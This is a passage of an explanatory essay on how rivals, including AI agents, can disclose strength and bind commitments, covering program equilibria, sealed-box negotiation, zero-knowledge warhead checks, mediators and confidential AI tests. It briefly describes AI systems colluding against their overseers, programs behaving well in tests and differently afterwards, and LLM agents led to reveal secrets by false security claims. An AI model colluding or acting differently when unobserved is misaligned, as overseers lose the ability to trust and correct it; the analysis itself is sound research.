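- At each level of simulation there is a probability ε that it skips checks, either disclosing unconditionally or keeping to the deal once it knows that the rival has disclosed.

The programs share a random signal that makes them skip checks at the same level. The chain of simulations is certain to end once this happens at two levels in a row. The signal does not reveal how deep in the chain a program is, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real decision.

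Skipping checks makes the program slightly exploitable. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a player can gain no more than

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by submitting some other program, where ū is the largest payoff that any player can get in the game. When ε is 0.01, δ is about 0.02 of that maximum. This is a worst case, and in the example country 1 would have no reason to cheat. It would escape punishment about 2% of the time and get 0.48 otherwise, for an average of at most about 0.49, compared with 0.65 from the deal.

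But δ limits only what a cheat can gain, so an honest player's losses could still be large. Even while the program is punishing a rival, it has a small chance of disclosing its owner's secret to that rival. A 1% chance of exposing a weak point worth 0.15 hardly matters, but the same chance of exposing how to disable a country's nuclear forces would matter.

A smaller ε reduces both risks but takes far more computation. With ε at 0.01, the programs go through about 10,100 levels of simulation on average before they skip checks at two levels in a row. The number of program calls grows exponentially with depth, so the programs would have to store and reuse earlier results to finish at all. With ε at 0.1, the average depth falls to 110 levels, but δ rises to 0.23.

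Some deals require the shared signal. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that programs which simulate each other cannot reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share randomness. Rivals who plan to settle by lottery already need a random source that both trust, so this requirement adds little to what they must agree on.

### Fake copies

All of this assumes that each side will act on the code it shows. A side could show its rival a program that honours the deal and then run a different one, an obstacle DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about programs that learn only part of what there is to know about each other. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that looks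 the same to its opponent but acts differently. If both players can do this, inspection achieves nothing, and the only stable outcomes without randomization are those of the original game.

Their theorem covers games in which nobody has private information, but the reasoning also applies to a settlement. If country 1 could secretly replace a program that respects the weak point with one that attacks it, country 2 would in effect be disclosing unconditionally. Testing the program would not solve the problem, because it could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. A settlement over a great prize may also happen only once, so its conditions would be hard to reproduce in a test.

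One reply is that inspectors could read the program directly on the machine that runs it. Some processors can also issue an attestation, a certificate that identifies the program they are running. These checks make it harder to swap in a different program, but they don't cover systems running elsewhere. A government could bind the AI system that negotiates for it and leave its army under the control of officers who are not bound. More capable AI systems might be better at both checking each other and deceiving, and nobody knows which ability would grow faster.

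Rivals may be able to cooperate without seeing everything about each other. In experiments with populations of programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led the populations to settle on more of it. They regard this partly as a danger, because AI systems that can verify each other's commitments well enough to avoid a conflict could also collude against the people meant to oversee them.

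### Reading code inside a sealed box

An AI agent that shows its genuine code may expose its secret to a rival that has not yet committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two remedies. The agent might keep the code for its strategy separate from the code that holds its private information, and show only the first. If the two cannot be separated, each agent could place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code but could take no action outside the box except to report each commitment device's decision to the original agents. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had withheld, the box would delete its contents.

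The box does not act as a mediator, because the copies make all the decisions and the box only keeps information in. For a settlement lottery it could release just the odds, or even hold the draw inside and release only the winner's name. (Cryptography offers other ways to compute a result without sharing the inputs.)

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a box of this kind for selling inventions. An inventor has to reveal an idea to show that it is worth buying, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay. To solve this, AI agents bargain for the two parties inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. If the agents agree, the environment releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything. In the paper's model, this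 leads an inventor who would otherwise disclose nothing to disclose fully.

Such hardware is not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues spread the secret across devices from several providers, k of which would have to collude to reconstruct it. If each breach has a probability p of detection and a provider that is caught pays a penalty C, the scheme is safe for secrets worth no more than

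Φ = kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With three colluding providers and a detection probability of one-half, the limit Φ is 21 times the penalty. Many commercial inventions would be worth less than that. For a more valuable secret, the paper recommends disclosing only a part worth Φ. A secret that could decide a war might be worth more than any penalty a chip company could pay, and a government that broke into the hardware in its own territory might face no penalty at all.

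The agents inside the box also have to trust it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether ten language models from several companies do. Each model acted as an inventor's agent and answered a buyer's questions about one of ten inventions. Another model scored how much the answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
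|---|---|
| They are not secure | 0.30 |
| They are secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| They are secure, and the attestation passes | 0.47 |
| They are secure, but the attestation fails | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim that the box was secure raised average disclosure by almost half, so a rival might have obtained secrets from some of these models by lying about its security. When attestation succeeded, seven of the ten models disclosed more than they did after the unsupported claim, but three disclosed less, two of them by about 71%. All ten disclosed less when attestation failed.

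Bottazzi and Park ran the models on ordinary servers with made-up attestation results, so the test measured how the models reacted to evidence, not the security of any hardware. In an earlier trial, they had language models negotiate in the board game Diplomacy under the same kind of protection. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more. Newer models may handle such evidence better, but in early 2026 secure hardware alone would not have been enough to make agents use it well.

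### What agents can check, and when

The disclosed information may also be too complicated to understand. Clifton suggests that for very complex AI civilizations, the only way to learn how willing they are to fight might be to run expensive simulations of what they would do in many situations. It might also be hard to confirm that the information they disclosed was genuine.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearer version of this problem. A neural network's strategy is spread over millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret, and no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The paper's method therefore has language models write strategies as readable code. Each model reads its opponent's code and improves its own over repeated rounds, using the results of play and automatic tests. The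 method worked on several standard coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. Agents in such games mostly want the same thing, so these results are weak evidence that the method would work between rivals with secrets.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language-model agents submit programs that receive each other's source code. The submitted programs analysed an opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it. Program-based bargaining is therefore more than a theoretical idea, at least for short programs written to be read.

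Agents can refuse to deal with any rival whose behaviour they cannot verify, so they do not have to predict every possible rival. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than a set limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit this program, and two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. However, a trustworthy rival with complicated code may fail the test.

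*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sharing of source code in DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach may be impractical. Its agents instead learn by trial and error to make commitments in three stages. Each agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the proposals become binding, and otherwise everyone acts freely. These agents earned more than agents trained with several other methods on tasks where private and common interests conflict. A similar procedure could bind rivals to a random draw once they had agreed on the odds, but it would not help them find the odds, because the paper's agents all see the same situation and have no secret strength to prove. The game also enforces the agents' commitments, whereas real rivals would have to arrange enforcement themselves.

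Clifton warns that AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design more transparent successors. A system that stopped to build such a successor might also fall behind a rival that did not.

### Commitments that clash

Conditional commitments can fail even if both sides can read and trust them. Independently trained AI systems may express their commitments so differently that neither can confirm that the other meets its conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton think developers might have to coordinate to prevent this. Their program requires less coordination because it accepts any code that produces the right behaviour, but both sides' programs must still aim at the same deal.

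Suppose country 2 is strong, so that its acceptable range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Country 1 has bound itself to concede no more than 0.65, and country 2 has bound itself to accept no less than 0.75. Each demand is reasonable, but together they lead to a war in which the two countries lose 0.2 between them. The more firmly each side has bound itself, the harder the war is to avoid. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as a reason why credible commitments might make conflict between AI systems worse, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.

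Clifton suggests adding further layers of commitment, so that if two demands clash, both sides move to a second bargaining procedure, and to a third if that fails. In a related safeguard, called a safe Pareto improvement, the parties agree in advance to change what happens in a clash so that neither can end up worse off, for example by replacing the war with a lottery at the same odds. But this safeguard also depends on strong powers to commit and disclose. Each side might make tougher demands if a clash became much less harmful, unless the agreement prevented this.

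A partial improvement in commitment ability could also be worse than none, because more credible commitments may encourage threats. Clifton reports that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal models support this concern. For example, suppose one side can threaten war unless its rival gives up an extra 0.1 of the odds, and carries out the threat with probability c if the rival resists. War would reduce the threatening side's payoff by 0.1. It would reduce the payoff of half of all rivals by 0.15 and of the other half by 0.4, and the threatening side cannot tell which kind it faces.

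- If c is 0.2, no rival gives in, because resisting costs at most 0.08 on average. Threats are not worth making, and there is no war.
- If c is 0.5, the rivals with more to lose give in and the others resist. Threats now pay on average, and war follows a quarter of the time.
- If c is 0.9, every rival gives in and there is no war.

In this example, perfect commitment ability would remove the risk of war, but raising one side's ability from 0.2 to 0.5 would create it. Clifton proposes designing AI systems to be cautious about making commitments, and instructing their overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage.

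### When the loser knows the secret

Disclosure creates a problem for a lottery that it need not create for a division of the prize. Suppose the weaker side would win a war with probability 0.15, and fighting would cost it 0.2. If it loses the lottery, it gets nothing, but it accepts the result because a war would be worth −0.05. Now suppose the weaker side learns enough from the stronger side's disclosure to raise its probability of winning to 0.25. War is then worth 0.05, so the weaker side has a reason to fight if it loses the lottery.

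If the two had divided the prize, the weaker side would hold a share of 0.15 and would not risk it for a war worth 0.05, whereas the loser of a random draw has no share to protect.

The stronger side is even more tempted to break its word. If it lost the lottery, it would still expect to win a war with probability 0.85, or 0.75 after its disclosure. A lottery is self-enforcing only if each side's cost of fighting, as a share of the prize's value, is at least as large as its probability of winning, so the two costs must add up to at least the whole value of the prize. In most disputes, something has to bind the stronger side even without disclosure, and disclosure can mean that the weaker side has to be bound too.

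In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose that the weaker side should forget what it learned. They imagine two generals who inspect each other's secret weapons, negotiate a settlement, and then take a pill that erases chosen memories, so neither can later use what they saw to attack. In the example, the loser's estimate would return to 0.15 and the loser would accept the result. Although human generals cannot do this, an AI agent in a sealed box could, because the box can delete the agent's memory. However, researchers have found ways to extract information from such hardware, for instance by timing its operations. Some information also survives deletion, because surprisingly good odds for a rival suggest that the rival has a secret worth looking for.

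Forgetting doesn't restrain a stronger side that loses the draw. The rivals would also need something that punishes a breach or makes it impossible. Each could deposit valuables that it would forfeit by fighting. If fighting would cost each side 0.2 of the prize's value, the weaker side would have to deposit only 0.05, but the stronger side would have to deposit at least 0.55. Clifton mentions a more drastic option for AI systems, which is to jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If the rivals handed their forces over to it before the draw, the loser would have nothing left to fight with.

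## Showing the odds without showing the capability

A side that could prove how strong it is without revealing anything else would not need binding promises or erased memories, because its rival would learn no secret to exploit. Such partial disclosure is simple in a model, but most practical methods either reveal more than the odds or don't fully prove them.

### What partial disclosure would achieve

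If the inspectors in the weak-point example could measure country 2's army without learning where the weak point is, disclosure would not harm country 2. As long as a strong country 2 got some of the saving from peace, unraveling would resume, and the two countries would settle without a sneak attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this result to players who can prove any true statement about themselves and can bind their actions, but cannot make disclosure depend on what the other side has promised. As with conditional disclosure, an outcome must be feasible and must give each player at least what it would get under punishment. Partial disclosure also requires that, once the players have disclosed everything unraveling leads them to disclose, no type can gain by posing as another type that is still possible.

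A settlement lottery at 0.7 meets this condition. After the inspection, country 1 knows that it faces a strong army with a weak point in either the north or the south. Both types of strong army would get the same odds, so neither gains by pretending to be the other, and country 1 does not need to know which it faces.

The condition can fail when a good deal depends on facts that nobody reveals. In the all-pay auction described earlier, the two firms could save nearly all their spending if the one that valued the prize more bid a token amount and the other bid nothing. A firm with a value of 0.8 would then have an 80% chance of winning almost for free, raising its expected profit from 0.32 to nearly 0.64. But each firm would claim to have the higher value, and in the equilibrium where both stay silent, neither proves it. The option of partial disclosure doesn't make this deal possible, though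 conditional disclosure does. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider it an open question when partial disclosure will reveal enough.

### Inspections

The most direct way to prove strength is to let the rival inspect bases, factories or records. The rival then learns whatever its inspectors see, including things outside the purpose of the inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

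In their model, side B may secretly invest in arms, and side A may respond by arming too or by going to war. Both would do better if B agreed not to arm and A rewarded it with better terms. B decides whether to let A monitor it. B cheats if A's chance of detecting an investment is too low, but if B allows too much access, A learns so much about B's defences that it would rather attack than keep the deal. For example, no inspection scheme can work if it takes a 60% chance of detection to deter cheating but any access that gives A more than a 50% chance also makes an attack worthwhile.

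In the model, if monitoring showed A only whether B was arming, a deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. B could safely let A watch as closely as A liked.

The inspected side may be protecting something other than a weapon. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct international inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. The United States was helping Hussein's opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

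Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have opened these sites safely. This is a strong claim, because the war had several possible causes. They also cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for the usual explanation of Iraq's behaviour, which is that Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

Between the world wars, Britain wanted to hide its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low some stocks of war material had fallen. Its First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's guarantee against a German attack. But the great powers agreed to limit large warships, because spies and journalists could count those without inspectors.

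The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 used partial disclosure. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites anywhere and at any time, but later decided it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks it asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would check whether departing missiles were of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought this scheme would catch enough.

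A sensor can recognize a type of missile, but inspectors setting settlement odds would have to estimate who would win a war, which requires knowing about readiness, supplies and plans. A rival could exploit that information. To prevent this, the rivals could let inspectors from a third party see everything and report only the odds. Coe and Vaynman think a third party that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the problem in principle. In practice, both sides would have to trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep spies out of their teams.

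### Mediators

A mediator can help even if neither side shows any evidence. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two rivals who are each strong or weak and cannot prove which. Each privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then either recommends terms or gives up, and the rivals fight unless both accept. Neither side has to reveal a weapon or plan that the other could exploit.

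Suppose each rival has an even chance of being strong, a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.64 to a strong side that faces a weak one, and 0.4 to each side when they are equally strong. The model divides the prize, but both sides are risk-neutral, so the terms can be settlement odds. The best possible mediator behaves as follows:

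- If both sides say they are weak, it recommends an even draw.
- If only one says it is strong, the mediator recommends odds of 0.64 for that side 69% of the time and an even draw 31% of the time.
- If both say they are strong, it recommends an even draw 43% of the time and otherwise gives up, and they fight.

A strong side would fight if it knew that its rival was weak, so the mediator sometimes recommends an even draw to an unequal pair to keep the strong side unsure. A strong side that receives this recommendation thinks there is a 42% chance that its rival is weak, which makes fighting worth 0.5 to it on average, the same as the draw.

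This confidentiality makes it less costly for a weak side to admit its weakness, and the risk of war discourages it from claiming strength.

The table compares the mediator with other ways of exchanging information. The first three figures follow from the paper's formulas, and the last is based on the assumption that both sides can prove their strength safely and settle at matching odds.

| Exchange of information | Chance of peace |
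|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Direct talks, without proof | 79% |
| Best possible mediator, without proof | 86% |
| Safe proof of strength | 100% |

Hörner and colleagues prove that this mediator would prevent at least as many wars as an arbitrator who could impose terms. But a mediator who never walked away would do no better than direct talks. The rivals must also trust the mediator to treat them equally and keep their secrets.

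The advantage of private mediation depends on what each side is keeping secret. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no benefit from it in a model where each side's secret was its cost of fighting, not its chance of winning.

### Proving a fact without revealing it

Cryptographers can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags that contain the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number.

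Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag of marbles into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, Bob can be fairly sure that the bags held the same number, but he cannot tell how many marbles came from the bags.

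If the bags were unequal, Alice could cheat only by rigging one pair of buckets to hide the difference and hoping that Bob left that pair until last. She would have a one-in-ten chance of success, or one in a hundred if they repeated the whole procedure.

Glaser and colleagues proposed in 2012 to verify nuclear warheads in a similar way. An inspector wants to know that a warhead is genuine before its owner dismantles it, but the owner must keep the design secret. A beam of neutrons shines through the warhead onto a bank of detectors. The detectors would otherwise record an image of the design, so the owner first loads them with random counts that make the image unreadable. The inspector can still compare the readings from two objects if their detectors started with the same counts. In computer simulations with a simplified model of a warhead's core, the method detected the removal of 800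 grams of plutonium.

They published a later version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). As Glaser (2015) describes it, the owner preloads the detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. If a detector would count 3,000 neutrons behind a genuine warhead and the agreed total is 5,000, the owner preloads 2,000. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 5,000, which reveals nothing about the design.

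An owner with a fake warhead could preload the negative of the fake instead. To prevent this, the owner presents the test item alongside a reference warhead, and the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on each. A fake has a 50% chance of being tested with the wrong set and exposed. After five rounds, its chance of going undetected is 1 in 32.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the scheme in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found two main weaknesses. The test shows only that objects are alike, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. The inspector therefore needs independent grounds for trusting the reference warhead, such as evidence that it came from a deployed missile. Someone must also guard the reference warhead between inspections.

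The other weakness is that a faulty test can reveal the secret. If the warhead is slightly out of line with the detectors, the outlines of its parts show up. If the neutron beam never came on, the detectors would display the complete negative. Even errors too small to notice in a single test could add up to a readable image over many inspections.

### Computing the odds together

Checking whether two objects match is much simpler than working out who would win a war. The rivals would first need to agree on a model of the fight, such as Clifton's war simulator, that turns facts about both sides into a win probability. They could then run it using secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to one another. Each rival would enter its forces, weapons and plans, and both would see only the odds. DiGiovanni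 and Clifton mention such cryptographic methods as a possible way to build their commitment devices.

The computation would hide the inputs but would not check that they were true. A country could enter figures for an army that did not exist, so each input would need to be verified separately, perhaps by inspectors or by a test like the one for warheads.

Negotiating the model could itself give the secret away. An air war model built before stealth aircraft would probably have assumed that radar could detect any bomber. If the owner of a stealth bomber had asked to add a setting for aircraft that radar could barely detect, its rival would have learned what to prepare for.

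The odds can also reveal a rival's strength. If the model gives each side odds in proportion to its strength, a side that enters 60 and receives odds of 0.6 can work out that its rival entered 40. Rivals who want odds that match their strength have to accept this disclosure. The greater danger is that the odds hint at where the strength comes from.

Suppose country 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that country 2 has secretly broken into its missile network. If it has, country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7. If it has not, its win probability is most likely 0.5, but there is a 10% chance that good troops raise it to 0.7. When the computation gives country 2 odds of 0.7, country 1 should raise its estimate of a break-in to

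0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.53.

It would then have good reason to search the network, although nobody had mentioned a break-in.

The rivals could reduce this leak by having the computation also run the draw and announce only the winner. Country 1's estimate of the chance of a break-in would then rise from 10% to only 13% if country 2 won, and fall to about 6% if country 2 lost. But both sides would have to accept the result of a draw whose odds they never saw.

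Running the computation repeatedly would reveal more. If country 1 could run it again with an extra division in the north, and then with one in the south, it could see which change improved its odds more and infer where country 2 planned to attack. The rivals should therefore fix their inputs in advance and run the computation only once.

### Confidential tests of AI systems

An owner can prove some things about an AI system more easily than about an army, because a computer can run the tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would run a rival's test on the owner's model and tell both sides only the result. The rival would not see the model's weights or design, and because the test would also stay hidden, the owner could not train the model to do well or badly on it. Researchers have built a prototype using existing confidential computing,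 which shields data inside a processor.

Both sides would have to trust the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the problem of securing basic tests of this kind is nearly solved in theory, but that existing chips may not withstand attacks by states. The rivals could run the tests in a data centre that both trust, but it might still be hard to confirm that the model's owner had brought the right one.

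A substitute model is a more serious problem for a treaty that limits AI than for a settlement lottery. Under a treaty, an owner could hide a powerful model and present a weak one. An owner that wants good settlement odds wants to appear strong, and it cannot present a better model than it has. But it could present one that would be too expensive to use widely in a war.

Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the need to trust hardware. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the leading type still required enormous extra computation in early 2025 and did not hide an AI model's architecture. The paper describes confidential computing as more promising for international agreements. Whichever method the rivals used, they would get a test score and would still need an agreed model to turn it into odds.

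### Demonstrations that the owner selects

States usually show their strength more crudely, by choosing a test and publishing the result. A missile that works half the time has a 94% chance of at least one hit in four attempts, so a film of one hit proves little unless the rival knows how many attempts were made.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who runs one public test and may then run more in private and disclose only the results it likes. Selective disclosure stops being a problem if everyone knows how many extra tests the sender can run. A state known to have exactly four missiles to spare could fire all four and publish every result, even if some launches tested nothing of interest. If the rival doesn't know how many missiles the state can spare, it can't be sure it has seen every result.

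In one of their examples, the receiver has three possible responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. In a military version, the sender has a weapon that either works or does not, and the receiver is its rival. The rival concedes nothing if it thinks the chance that the weapon works is below one-third, makes the largest concession if it thinks the chance is above two-thirds, and makes the middle one otherwise.

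Suppose a public test leaves the chance at exactly one-third, just enough for the middle concession. But the rival also thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner could run a decisive test in private, and would publish the result if the weapon worked. If the owner then publishes nothing, the rival lowers its estimate to

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3) = 0.2

and concedes nothing. An owner that had no way to run another test would suffer just as much from this suspicion.

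Dai and colleagues prove that this loss of credibility depends on what the receiver may believe after the best public test. If the sender would want to improve one of those beliefs by proving more, enough uncertainty about hidden tests can make the sender worse off in every equilibrium. Otherwise, there is always an equilibrium in which hidden tests do no harm.

The owner can avoid suspicion by running a public test that completely settles how strong it is. If settlement odds equal the rival's estimate of the owner's win probability, the owner loses nothing on average by doing this, because good and bad results balance out. But the most conclusive test is also likely to show the most detail that a rival could exploit.

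The rivals could also agree to register all tests in advance, though experience with medicines suggests that they would need to enforce this. Dai and colleagues cite a review that found that only about 41% of clinical trials with results due to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. Or the weapon owner's rival could choose the test, but it might choose the one that would reveal the most about how to counter the weapon.

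Even truthful disclosures can mislead a cautious rival. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) study a game between two players. Player A judges each option by its worst possible result, and player B can make truthful, binding statements about its own future moves.

In the simplest example, player A goes left or right, and player B then chooses between two outcomes. Going left gives A either 0 or 2, and going right gives A either 1 or 3. A goes right because the worst result there is better, and B's choice then gives A 3 and B 2. If B instead announces beforehand that it will respond to left by choosing the outcome that gives A 2, the worst result on the left becomes 2, so A goes left. A then gets 2 instead of 3, and B gets 3 instead of 2.

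B needs few such disclosures, even in a long game. If each player has n two-way choices, B needs at most n disclosures to bring about any outcome that can be reached in this way. With ten choices each, the game has more than a million possible endings, but B never needs more than ten disclosures.

These disclosures concern future moves and do not prove strength. They work only because A ignores B's interests. In the example, B would have made the same choice on the left without announcing it, so a player who had considered B's interests would have learned nothing from the announcement and gone right. But a government that judged settlement terms by their worst case could make A's mistake with evidence of strength if it let its rival decide which facts to prove.
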